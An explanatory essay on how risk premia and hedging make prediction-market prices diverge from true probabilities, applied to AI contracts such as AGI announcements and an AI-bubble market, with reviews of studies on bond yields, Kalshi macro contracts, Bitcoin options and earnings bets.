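An extra dollar matters more to people who are short of money. Let k be the value to a trader of an extra dollar if the event happens, divided by its value if the event does not happen. If the event would not affect her finances, k is 1. If it would make her lose her job, k is above 1, and if it would make her rich, k is below 1.

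Suppose she knows the physical probability q. If she buys one YES contract at price p, she gains 1 − p with probability q, and each dollar of that gain counts k times. She loses p with probability 1 − q. The purchase makes her neither better nor worse off when

qk(1 − p) = (1 − q)p, which gives p = qk/(qk + 1 − q)

With k = 1, the price p equals the probability q. For an event with a 20% chance, k = 1.5 gives a price of 27 cents and k = 0.5 gives 11 cents. Economists call p the risk-neutral probability, because someone who ignored risk would find the price fair if the event had that probability. Since p depends on both q and k, neither can be worked out from the price alone.

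Equivalently, the odds implied by the price, p/(1 − p), are k times the odds of the event, q/(1 − q), so the shift in percentage points is largest for contracts near 50 cents. A k of 1.5 turns a 50% probability into a price of 60 cents, but a 2% probability into only 3 cents. When Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 stood at 44 cents, the implied probability would have been 34% if k was 1.5 and 61% if k was 0.5.

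The essay *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets* gives an extreme example. An England football fan with log utility has $10. An England win is worth $10 to him, a defeat costs him the equivalent of $8, and everyone agrees that each has a 50% chance. He would pay up to 91 cents for a contract on defeat. The formula gives the same price of 10/11, since he feels as if he has $2 after a defeat and $20 after a win, which makes k equal to 10.

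### What a hedger adds to the price

A trader with log utility and no stake in the event buys in proportion to her wealth and to the gap between her probability and the price. Now give her something to lose. She is a translator with wealth y, and if the event happens she also loses L dollars of future earnings. She chooses the number of contracts x to maximise

q ln(y − L + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) ln(y − xp)

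Setting the derivative to zero and solving for x gives

x = y(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) + (1 − q)L/(1 − p)

The y term is the amount she would buy if she faced no loss, and the L term is her hedging demand. If the price equals her probability, the y term is zero and the L term equals L, so she insures herself in full. If the price is higher, she buys less. If she has $50, stands to lose $30 and thinks the event has a 20% chance, she still buys at any price below 38 cents.

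Suppose that all traders believe q, that they have total wealth Y, and that they would lose L between them. Purchases of YES and NO must balance, so

Y(q − p) + (1 − q)pL = 0, which gives p = qY/(Y − (1 − q)L)

With q = 20%, Y = 100 and L = 30, the price is 20/76, or 26.3 cents.

Say the translator holds $50 of that wealth and a speculator with no stake in the event holds the other $50. At 26.3 cents she buys about 16 contracts from him for $4.29. If the event happens, she ends up with $32 instead of $20, and he has $38. If it does not, she has $45.71 and he has $54.29. On average she loses about $1 on the contracts and he earns it, much as an insurer earns its margin. Neither has made a mistake, but across many such contracts, those priced at 26 cents would pay out only 20% of the time, so the prices would look badly calibrated.

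How far hedging moves the price depends on the size of the loss relative to the wealth in the market. If the traders had $1,000 in total instead of $100 and still stood to lose only $30, the price would be 20.5 cents. If every trader stood to lose 30% of their wealth, it would stay at 26.3 cents however many of them joined. *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets* makes the same point: "When everyone cares about an outcome, it skews the market odds." Arrowsmith can buy his contract from plenty of people who own no goats, but it is harder to find people whose finances AGI would not affect.

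### Which way each group pushes the price

The table shows the price each group would set if it traded alone on an event with a 20% chance. It assumes log utility, so k is the trader's wealth without the event divided by her wealth with it.

| Traders | Contract | k | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who would lose a third of their wealth to automation | AI can do their jobs | 1.5 | 27 cents |
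| Holders of AI shares who would lose 30% of their wealth if progress stalled | AI reaches a milestone | 0.7 | 15 cents |
| People whose wealth AI would double | AI reaches a milestone | 0.5 | 11 cents |
| Anyone | AI causes human extinction | 0 | 0 |

**Workers** who fear losing their jobs to AI want money if that happens, so they buy YES and raise the price. There are signs of this motive. Axios' *You can now see the odds of AI replacing your job* (2026) reports that anxiety about jobs is feeding bets on technology layoffs and on the AI bubble. More than $1.5 million had gone into a Kalshi market on the "Citrini scenario", a gloomy account of AI and the economy from a speculative essay. Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, said of the exchange's market on tech layoffs that "people should know and position accordingly", according to Finance Magnates' *A Tech Layoff 'Fear Gauge'*. But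 a frightened person may buy simply because she thinks layoffs are likely, and her purchase looks the same as a hedge.

In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, so their consumption falls by 25%. With the paper's risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, times as much to a worker as before. At that k, a contract on an event with a 20% chance would cost 44 cents. The paper assumes how bad the leap would be rather than estimating it from data. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write everything after the preface as an experiment, and says in the preface that one of the paper's other results is wrong as stated.

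An investor whose AI shares depend on fast progress loses money if a milestone does not arrive. She hedges by buying NO, which lowers the price of YES. If the contract is on a setback, she hedges by buying YES, which raises its price. For example, Polymarket's contract on "the AI bubble bursts" pays off when her shares fall. With a k of 1.5, its October price of 6 cents would imply a probability of 4%.

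**People who expect AI to make them rich** would also rather hold NO, because a dollar is worth more to them if AI falls short of their hopes. Founders and staff of AI companies, for example, often own shares that would soar if the technology succeeded. The effect can be much larger than that of ordinary disagreement about AI. Someone who thinks AGI by 2030 is 60% likely, and expects to be ten times richer if it comes, should pay no more than 13 cents for a YES contract on it. This group probably includes many of the people who know most about AI progress.

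Most leaderboard contracts, such as those on whether Google or Anthropic will top a ranking at the end of the month, concern outcomes that affect the finances of only a few employees and shareholders. For everyone else, k is close to 1. Hedging is a serious concern for contracts on AGI, mass layoffs, a crash in AI shares or the price of computing power.

### When the winnings are worthless

If an event would wipe out humanity, nobody could spend the payout. Then k is 0 and the price is 0 whether traders put the chance at 1% or 90%, so a price near zero carries no information about the risk. The only reason to buy YES is the hope of reselling it before the event, while anyone who buys NO collects in every future in which people still exist.

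Money could also lose its value because everyone has all they want. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, treat extinction and a "post-scarcity" economy alike, since an extra dollar is worth nothing in either. They also prove that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on the futures in which money keeps some value. An event contract's price relative to a safe bond that pays on the same date therefore reflects the chance of the event within those futures only.

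Suppose there is a 20% chance of AGI before 2030, and in half of those cases money is worthless by the time the contract pays. Those cases don't affect the price, which leaves a 10% chance of AGI and an 80% chance of no AGI, so the contract costs 10/90, or 11 cents. Setting k = 0.5 gives the same price, because k is an average over all the ways the event could turn out.

k depends on when the contract pays. A contract on OpenAI announcing AGI pays soon after the announcement. If disaster or abundance followed ten years later, the winner would have had ten years to spend the money, so k need not be low.

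Disasters that leave survivors, such as a depression or a wave of unemployment, have the opposite effect. They make people poorer, so k is above 1 and contracts on them are priced above their probability. As the event gets worse, the contract's price first rises further above the probability, then falls towards zero once money stops mattering. AI shares behave similarly in Chen's model. Households pay a premium for them as protection against losing their income to AI, and that premium shrinks as the risk rises that the leap in AI kills everyone.

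### What interest rates might reveal

The price of an event contract depends on both the probability of the event and the value of a dollar if the event happens. A government bond pays the same amount whatever happens, so its price depends mainly on how much lenders value a future dollar, averaged over all outcomes. If investors thought that AI would soon make money worthless or much less useful, they should not want to lend for 30 years at low interest rates.

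Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in January 2023. It starts from the Ramsey rule, a standard equation for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation):

r = ρ + σg

In this formula, ρ measures how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they will not be alive, g is the economy's growth rate, and σ measures how strongly people want to spread their consumption evenly over time. People who expect to be much richer, or dead, save less and borrow more, which raises interest rates. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) in the next 30 to 50 years, or the bond market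 was badly mispriced.

Those figures assume that people are certain about future growth. When lenders are uncertain, they weight each outcome by the value of a dollar in it, as traders in event contracts do. Suppose they see a 20% chance that growth immediately jumps to 30% a year and stays there for a decade, and otherwise expect 2%. With σ = 1, a dollar in the fast-growing future is worth 9% of a dollar in the ordinary one, and the ten-year rate rises by only about two percentage points. Low rates are thus strong evidence against lenders believing that transformation is nearly certain, but weaker evidence against their giving it a 20% chance.

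*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version, adds evidence that real interest rates track growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds have been followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results. The evidence on extinction risk is indirect because there is no record of how that risk has changed. The 2023 post cites a finding that people who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

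Decker (2025) objects in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* that growth also brings better and entirely new goods. If a dollar in 2040 can buy things that no money can buy today, people may want to save more for 2040, and interest rates could fall.

Another objection is that AI may enrich only a minority. Chow and colleagues had already replied that asset prices reflect the wishes of the wealthy, so rates should rise even then, and that growth of 30% a year would in any case benefit most people. In Caleb Maresca's model, however, the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain the mechanism as one in which the gains from AI go to owners of risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may lose labour income. Those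 savers have a k above 1. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) finds instead that interest rates rise, because people in its model compete to own wealth before AI arrives.

It is also unclear who would correct a wrong interest rate. An investor sure of imminent extinction gains nothing from a bet that pays out afterwards. She could spend more now, but a few thousand people doing so would not move the global bond market. She could profit from a trade before then only if other savers came to share her view in time, so she would be betting on their opinions.

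Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas the Ramsey rule predicts a rise if each release made transformative AI seem closer. The fall was clear around the 17 releases where the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, but not around the 13 where it moved later.

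The result is somewhat fragile because it rests on only 30 dates. It remains statistically significant when any single release is removed, but not when certain groups of two or three are. If the result is right, lenders placed slightly more value on a future dollar when AI sped up. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in a ten-year yield raises the bond's price by about 1%. The same effect would slightly raise the price of an AI milestone contract.

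Investors' reasoning is much less clear. In the simplest model, each release either cut expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to almost 1.5 points of growth or almost 3 points of risk. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large, and they consider other explanations, including Maresca's. Rich households might put much of their gains from AI into bonds. Or faster growth might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, because tax revenue rises with growth much faster than spending does. But the cost of insuring against a US government default showed no strong pattern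 around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

Daniel Björkegren repeated the exercise in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) and added releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the open-weight releases, and the total effect of all releases was hard to distinguish from zero. Company spending suggests optimism about growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), Wachter and Wachter note that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, were on course to roughly double that in 2026, and risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match the spending.

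These papers differ on whether a dollar becomes more or less valuable when AI advances. Until economists settle that, nobody can say which way or how far hedging by the average investor would push the price of an AGI contract.

### Do hedgers trade AI contracts?

Hedging affects the price only if people exposed to the risk trade the contract. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) argues that few of them do. Banks and exchanges have a strong incentive to build a product when many people want to hedge a risk, and they have built thousands of derivatives since the early 1980s. The most popular contracts on Kalshi at the time were on US interest rates, which traders could already bet on in futures markets. The article infers that demand for hedging with other event contracts is small.

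The sums in AI markets fit this view. Suppose a software developer would lose $300,000 in future earnings if AGI arrived. To insure herself fully, she would need about 300,000 contracts that each pay $1, which would cost $132,000 at 44 cents each. Traders put $358,000 into Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI in 2025, so three such developers could have put in more than everyone else combined. The contract would also protect her poorly. OpenAI could announce AGI without affecting her job, or her employer could replace her with software that nobody calls AGI. AI shares are an easier choice because she can buy them in any amount and, unlike an event contract, they tend to earn a return while she waits.

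Contracts on computing power ought to suit hedgers better, because companies that rent GPUs are exposed to the price on which the contracts settle. But in August 2026, Bloomberg's Emily Nicolle wrote in a column republished by Advisor Perspectives that barely anyone was trading them. Kalshi's busiest computing market that month had a little over $100,000 in volume, and Polymarket's had about half that. Two days before closing, Kalshi's estimate of the rent for a benchmark Nvidia chip was typically off by 10%. Nicolle suspects that the contracts are the wrong product for the customers, since most companies pay for AI by the token (the unit of text that models process). Kalshi's contract on the price of OpenAI's tokens also had almost no volume.

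Hedging on prediction markets is nevertheless growing. *Prediction markets are now 'bespoke insurance' for businesses* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an unnamed Los Angeles hospitality group that placed a $60,000 trade on Kalshi to make up for revenue it would lose if the Dodgers missed the World Series. Kalshi is designing contracts that large funds and companies can use to hedge, according to The Information's *How Kalshi Is Spinning Up New Markets for Big Investors*. Institutional trading on Kalshi rose by 4,124% in six months, but Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, found it unclear how much of this was hedging. Hedge funds were testing their models, brokers were arranging some real hedges, and an economist thought that parlays, which combine several bets into one, explained most of the growth.

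Kalshi has a reason to play up such examples, because it points to hedging when critics call prediction markets legalised gambling, as Fortune (2026) noted in August. TechSpot's *Kalshi calls itself a hedging platform now* reports that the critics are unconvinced. The known cases involve goats, baseball and ice cream, and none involves a worker or a company hedging against AI progress.

Hedging probably has little effect on the prices of most AI contracts in late 2026, but that could change quickly. AI markets are so small that a few companies hedging large exposures could move one. CME Group, the largest US futures exchange, plans to launch futures on computing power, which could draw hedgers to event contracts or away from them.

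### Who takes the other side

When a hedger pays 26.3 cents for a contract with a 20% chance of paying out, a speculator with no stake in the event can buy NO at 73.7 cents and earn 6.3 cents on average, a return of 8.6%. As more speculators join, the traders' total wealth Y grows while the hedgers' loss L stays the same, so the price falls towards 20 cents. With log utility, it reaches 21 cents when Y is about 17 times L. One large fund could supply that much wealth for almost any existing AI contract.

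*Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets* describes the same process in a bet on a coin flip. A small trader might buy heads at 48 cents and sell it at 52, a richer one would buy at 49 and sell at 51, and the gap shrinks as richer traders arrive. Car insurance works similarly, since insurers compete for customers and don't care whether any one driver crashes.

The profit may be too small to attract a fund, though. Total volume on Polymarket's contract on the highest Arena score in 2026 was $89,000. A gain of six cents on every dollar of that would be about $5,300, enough to pay an analyst only briefly. On a contract with almost four years to run, a total return of 8.6% is little more than 2% a year.

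Speculators also cannot remove a distortion if they share the preference that causes it. In the stock market, almost everyone would rather have money in bad times than in good ones, so no group of outsiders is large enough to bid the premium away. AGI could be an event of this kind, but the groups it would affect have opposite interests. A translator who would lose $30 wants to buy YES. An investor whose AI shares would gain $30 wants to sell YES, because the sale loses money only in the outcome where the investor is rich. Their hedges cancel out, so L is zero in the formula and the price is 20 cents even without speculators. The distortion therefore depends on which group is more eager to trade, and nobody has surveyed holders of these contracts to find out.

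The balance can also shift from month to month. Insurers' margins vary over the years, so, as *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets* points out, you can't recover a true probability from insurance prices by subtracting a fixed amount. The same is true of an AI contract. If its price jumps from 20 to 26 cents in a week of layoffs, traders may have learned something about AI, or more of them may have become frightened enough to pay for protection.

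## How large is the risk premium in event contracts?

In theory, hedging can push a price many points away from the probability or barely move it. Trading records alone are not enough to determine which happens in practice, because a risk premium and a mistake look the same in them. If contracts at 10 cents pay out 7% of the time, the buyers may have knowingly paid three cents extra for protection, or they may have overestimated the probability. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026), which infers inflation forecasts from Kalshi prices, notes that fees, market power and the gap between buying and selling prices can also separate a price from a probability.

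Some gaps between prices and probabilities plainly have causes other than a risk premium. A parlay pays only if several bets all win, so if the games are unrelated, its fair price is the product of the separate bets' prices. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) finds that Kalshi's parlays cost more than that, and that the excess grows with the number of bets. This holds even when the separate bets are almost perfectly calibrated, as bets on match winners are midway through trading. Hardly anyone's wealth depends on the combined result of four games, so the markup is not a payment for insurance. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026), which studies 41.6 million Kalshi trades, finds that customers bet too much on YES in markets that mostly settle NO. Market makers use the profit to cover what they lose to better-informed traders.

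A risk premium, unlike a mistake or a markup, must depend on the wealth traders have at stake. It also cannot raise the price of every outcome at once, because someone who buys a contract on each outcome takes no risk and always receives exactly one dollar.

### Contracts on jobs and retail sales

In October 2002 Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank opened Economic Derivatives, a now-closed market where investors could buy contracts that paid a dollar if a US statistic, such as the monthly change in jobs, fell in a given range. The auctions usually took place on the morning the statistic was published. Gürkaynak and Wolfers (2007), in *Macroeconomic Derivatives*, analysed 153 auctions covering jobs, retail sales, manufacturers' confidence and new claims for unemployment benefit. They sorted 2,235 contracts by price, and the share that paid out did not differ significantly from the price in any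 group.

They then worked out how large the premium ought to be. An announcement that changes a trader's wealth by a fraction z gives

k = (1 + z)^−γ

where k is again the relative value of a dollar if the event happens and γ is the trader's caution. For z, Gürkaynak and Wolfers used the movement of the S&P 500 share index in the half hour around each announcement. A jobs figure one standard deviation above the market's forecast raised the index by 0.37%. The other three statistics moved it by 0.11% or less, which the data could not distinguish from zero.

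A jobs figure two standard deviations below the forecast would therefore cost investors about 0.74% of their wealth. With log utility, a dollar is then worth 0.7% more than usual. With γ = 5, at the upper end of what economists find plausible, it is worth about 4% more. A contract with a 2.5% chance of paying out would then cost 2.6 cents, a premium of a tenth of a cent, which is less than the banks' fee of about a quarter of a cent. With γ = 5, prices would also understate the expected change in jobs by about 1,600, whereas surveys of economists had typically missed by 115,600.

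Gürkaynak and Wolfers also estimated γ from the prices. The 95% confidence interval was −182 to +27, and the central estimate implied that traders enjoy risk. They found this imprecision more informative than the estimate. When so little wealth is at stake, very different attitudes to risk produce nearly the same price.

The calculation applies to an investor who holds the whole share index. A worker who might lose her job has far more to lose from a bad labour market than her pension fund does, so the premium could be larger in a market full of such workers. With only 153 auctions, the calibration test would probably not detect a premium of a point or two.

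The formula gives a rough limit for contracts on AI model releases and leaderboards. If an event with a 50% chance would cut share prices by 1%, more than twice the effect of an ordinary surprise in the jobs figures, a trader with γ = 5 would pay 51.3 cents for a contract on it. Few leaderboard results can matter that much to the average investor, so a premium of more than about one percentage point would require traders with unusually large stakes in the outcome.

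### Inflation, unemployment and interest rates on Kalshi

Kalshi now sells contracts on many of the same statistics, and its customers include far more private individuals. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board working paper, compares Kalshi's prices with the usual forecasts, which are federal funds futures prices for the interest rate and Bloomberg's survey of economists for the other statistics. The table shows the average size of the error, in percentage points, on the day of each announcement since 2022.

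| Forecast | Benchmark | Kalshi, median outcome | Kalshi, mean outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.081 | 0.063 | 0.069 |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.107 | 0.117 |
| Federal Reserve's interest rate | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

Kalshi's median did better than the benchmark for inflation and the interest rate, although the inflation result is significant only at the 10% level. The perfect record on interest rates depends on one meeting, in September 2024, when Kalshi's traders leaned towards the half-point cut that the Federal Reserve then made. About 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi's errors were similar to those of the professionals the New York Fed surveys.

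Accurate forecasts of this kind do not rule out a premium. People who fear inflation would mainly bid up contracts on very high figures, which hardly changes the median. Diercks and colleagues therefore tested the whole range of prices. They scored each announcement by the probability that Kalshi's prices implied for a result at or below the actual one. If prices equal physical probabilities, the scores from many announcements should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

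Outcomes for core inflation and interest rates were in line with what prices implied. For overall inflation and unemployment, low figures occurred a little more often than prices implied, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.06. Diercks and colleagues call this "some evidence of risk premia" on higher inflation and higher unemployment, and judge the prices fairly well calibrated overall.

A risk premium would push prices in this direction, since both outcomes are unwelcome. But high core inflation is just as unwelcome, and its prices showed no such tilt. Another possible explanation is that customers bet too much on YES. Kalshi's contracts on these statistics pay YES if the figure is above a threshold, so this would also make high figures look too likely. That does not fit all four series either, because the interest-rate contracts have the same form and passed the test. The announcements also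 come from a single period, in which a few surprisingly low figures would be enough to produce the pattern. The test does not estimate how many points the premium might be.

In 2025, Kalshi's prices also implied much higher probabilities of severe outcomes, such as inflation above 4% or a shrinking economy, than the Survey of Professional Forecasters did. Survey answers contain no risk premium because respondents have no money at stake. The difference could be a risk premium, but Diercks and colleagues point out that amateur traders may expect worse outcomes than professional forecasters do.

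Angelini found a similar pattern after bad news. When monthly inflation came in 0.1 points above the Reuters consensus, Kalshi's prices implied about a 4.7-point higher chance that the next month's inflation would exceed 0.3%, while the average forecast stayed close to the consensus. Angelini interprets this as a change in beliefs about inflation risk, and the prices did help predict months of high inflation. But prices can help predict inflation and still be a cent or two too high, and they would also have risen if traders had become more willing to pay for protection after a bad month.

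The clearest sign of hedging in the Federal Reserve paper is in the options that banks and funds trade on SOFR, an interest rate on overnight loans. In mid-2025 the prices of these options implied that interest rates would most likely not be cut in late 2025, while Kalshi, futures and the New York Fed's survey all gave more weight to a cut. Diercks and colleagues suggest that institutions with large bond holdings were paying for protection against rates staying high. Part of the difference arose because SOFR was about 0.06 percentage points above the rate that the Federal Reserve steers. If Diercks and colleagues are right, the premium was in the options market, where the hedgers traded, and Kalshi's prices were closer to the survey because its customers had less to protect.

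### The same Bitcoin bet in two places

In September 2023, Polymarket had a contract that paid a dollar if Bitcoin ended the month above $27,000. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a call option with the same threshold, which pays the amount by which Bitcoin exceeds $27,000. The Black–Scholes formula, the standard model of option prices, converts the option's price into the price of a contract that pays a dollar above the threshold. Portnaya (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?*, compared this derived price with Polymarket's hour by hour. Over 214 hours, Polymarket's price averaged 40.4 cents and the derived price averaged 34.8 cents.

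An ordinary risk premium cannot explain this gap, because both prices already include it. People who own Bitcoin are richer when it rises, so an extra dollar may be worth less to them if Bitcoin ends the month above $27,000. If that dollar is worth 0.65 times as much as it would be in the other outcome (k = 0.65), an option-based price of 34.8 cents corresponds to a physical probability of 45%. But k is the same on both exchanges, because a dollar from Polymarket buys the same things as a dollar from Binance. Anyone able to trade on both could buy the payoff where it is cheaper, sell it where it is more expensive and keep most of the difference whatever Bitcoin did.

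The reasoning fails if the two exchanges have different customers and few can move money between them. Each group could then have its own k. Portnaya mentions this possibility, along with slow-moving capital and private customers who overpay for unlikely outcomes. The gap was widest when the option-based probability was low and when the contract had the longest to run, which fits a preference for long shots. The gap typically took about four hours to shrink by half.

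The comparison cannot show which price was closer to the physical probability. If that probability was 45%, Polymarket's 40.4 cents was the better estimate. A reader learns little about the chance of the event from the fact that two markets price it differently.

Portnaya's evidence is also thin. Across three Bitcoin contracts, the average gap was 6.3 points against options on Binance and 11 points against options on Deribit. For one of the three, Polymarket's price was below the Binance figure in most hours. Across four Ethereum contracts, the average gap was only 1.3 points, with one contract 19 points too high and the others slightly too low. Simulated trading on the Bitcoin gaps made money after costs, but over only 16 trades.

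A second study, whose abstract appears in The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2026), found that Polymarket's prices for Bitcoin and Ethereum bets broadly follow those derived from options. The two sets of prices differed most on unlikely outcomes, in volatile periods and after major economic shocks.

### Company earnings

Since September 2025, Polymarket has offered contracts on whether a company's earnings per share will beat analysts' forecasts. In *Financial Prediction Markets*, Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied 299 of these contracts, with an average volume of about $23,000, and argued that the risk premium is small enough to ignore. In their example, an investor who puts the chance at 60% and demands a return of 20% a year for taking the risk would pay 59.7 cents instead of 60 for a contract that settles in ten days. If she demanded only a safe return of 4% a year,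 she would pay 59.9 cents.

This example assumes that risk builds up day by day, but the whole risk of an earnings contract comes at the announcement. A trader should therefore ask for about the same payment for taking it whether she has to wait one day or ten. Gómez-Cram and colleagues argue more convincingly that one company's results have little effect on anyone's total wealth. An investor can also spread her money over hundreds of companies, so that good and bad surprises mostly cancel out.

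Their prices support this. One day before the announcements, YES contracts cost 70 cents on average, and 74% of them paid out. With 299 contracts, a four-point gap could be due to chance. If it were a risk premium, k would be about 0.82, and a trader with log utility would have to be about 22% richer when a company beat its forecast than when it missed. A much simpler explanation is that favourites tend to be slightly underpriced.

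Contracts on which company will lead an AI leaderboard resemble these earnings contracts. They are short-term, they concern a single firm's success, and a speculator can hold many of them, so their premia should be small too.

### One number for 290,730 contracts

Yang (2026), in *Are Prediction Market Prices Probabilities?*, takes a broader approach and estimates the gap with a single formula for contracts of all kinds:

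p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + λ)

Here p is the price and q the physical probability. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula converts the probability into a position on the bell curve, moves it by λ and converts it back into a price. If λ is zero, price and probability are equal. Actuaries call this formula the Wang transform and use it to price catastrophe insurance.

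Yang fitted λ to 290,730 settled contracts and forecasts and got 0.183. For an event with a 10% chance, Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.282. Adding 0.183 gives −1.099, and the price is Φ(−1.099), or 13.6 cents. Converting a price to a probability requires subtracting λ instead. A price of 10 cents gives −1.282 − 0.183 = −1.465, or a probability of 7.2%. Yang's page gives 8.4% for this case, which would require a λ of about 0.10, not 0.183.

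The table shows the estimates for each platform. Good Judgment and INFER, like Metaculus, collect forecasts without any trading.

| Platform | Contracts or questions | λ | What users stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 271,699 | +0.187 | Money |
| Polymarket | 14,723 | +0.164 | Money |
| Metaculus | 1,845 | +0.287 | Reputation |
| Good Judgment | 692 | +0.570 | Reputation |
| INFER | 90 | +0.635 | Reputation |
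| Manifold | 1,681 | −0.218 | Play money |

Kalshi accounts for 93% of the sample, so the overall figure is close to an average for that one exchange.

Yang (2026), in a submission to the CFTC titled *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, describes λ as payment for bearing risks that nobody can hedge elsewhere. The main evidence is that λ is negative on Manifold, where people trade with play money. Yang argues that if people were just misjudging probabilities, they would do so there too. The comment does not mention the results for the three reputation platforms, where λ is higher than on Kalshi even though users stake nothing and so cannot be charging for financial risk. At Good Judgment's λ of 0.570, forecasters would give 24% to an event with a 10% chance. Forecasters on these platforms seem to expect too many events to happen, or the sites may ask about events that sound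 likelier than they are. Whatever makes λ positive there could also affect Kalshi. On the research page, Yang is more cautious and notes that Manifold differs from the exchanges in its trading system, users and topics as well as its stakes.

The formula's deeper problem as a model of risk is that a positive λ raises the price of every YES contract, including favourites. At a λ of 0.183, a contract on an event with a 50% chance would cost 57.3 cents, and one with a 90% chance 92.8 cents. If ten companies had an equal chance of having the best AI model and exactly one had to win, each contract would cost 13.6 cents. All ten would cost $1.36 and pay one dollar for certain. No attitude to risk can justify that price, because the combination carries no risk. In real markets, traders sell when prices get so far out of line. The midpoint prices in Polymarket's market on Anthropic's valuation added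 up to about 101 cents, close to the one dollar the contracts pay in total.

For the same reason, the formula does not reproduce the favourite-longshot bias, contrary to the claim in the comment. Under that bias favourites are too cheap, but a positive λ implies that they are too expensive. At a price of 5 cents, Yang's formula and the line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to Kalshi's contracts both give a probability of 3.4%. At 95 cents, the fitted line gives 96.5% and the formula gives 92.8%. Using λ to correct the price of a favourite would therefore move it in the wrong direction. The estimate of λ is most likely positive because the sample contains so many overpriced long shots, and a model with only one parameter then treats every contract as overpriced.

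Yang also reports that λ is about zero in markets with more than $10,000 in volume. Extra trading should not remove a premium for a risk that everyone shares, so this suggests either that the risks are unrelated to most people's wealth or that λ is a pricing error that active traders correct. However, Bürgi and colleagues found overpriced long shots at every level of volume on Kalshi, so high-volume markets may be distorted too. Yang's estimate also shrinks as a contract approaches settlement, which fits a risk premium and a gradual correction of mistaken beliefs equally well.

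λ is also very sensitive to small errors at the extremes. A price that is three points too high gives a λ of about 0.08 if it should be 47 cents, and about 0.36 if it should be 2.5 cents. An event with a chance of one in a thousand that trades at Kalshi's minimum of one cent gives a λ of 0.76, which says something about the exchange's price steps and nothing about risk.

Yang's *What Prediction Markets Got Right (and Wrong) During the Final Four*, a study of one college basketball game, found that λ depended heavily on which model supplied the probability. Measured against a simple model based on the score, λ was 0.57 for the whole game and 0.13 for the part when either team could still win. Against ESPN's more refined model, it was 0.01 on Kalshi and 0.08 on Polymarket. Most AI contracts have no such model, so their λ would have to be estimated from outcomes alone.

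### The AI bubble at 6 cents

In October 2026, Polymarket's contract on the AI bubble bursting by the end of the year stood at 6 cents. 24/7 Wall St. told investors that traders were pricing in a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds through December", and that the figure carried weight because they had money at risk. But AI shares could fall a long way without meeting the contract's definition of a burst, so 94% is not the chance that they hold their value.

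Because traders have real money at risk, the price may also differ from the event's probability, since holders of AI shares would pay extra for money that arrives after a crash. The table uses Gürkaynak and Wolfers' formula to show the physical probability implied by a price of 6 cents, depending on how much wealth a typical trader would lose and how risk-averse she is.

| Loss if the bubble bursts | Log utility (γ = 1) | Very cautious (γ = 5) |
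|---|---|---|
| 0.74%, as for a very bad jobs figure | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 4.3% | 1.1% |

If the loss is as small as those in the Economic Derivatives market, risk aversion hardly matters. With a loss of 20% or 30%, the physical probability could be anywhere from 1% to 5%. The table covers only the risk premium, and a long shot priced at 6 cents may also be overpriced for other reasons.

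Outcomes will not show which figure is right. If the true chance is 4%, a researcher would need the results of nearly 400 independent contracts of this kind to distinguish it from 6% with reasonable confidence. Quarterly contracts on whether an AI bubble has burst are few, and their outcomes are far from independent. Researchers will have to estimate the premium from people's exposure, as Gürkaynak and Wolfers did.

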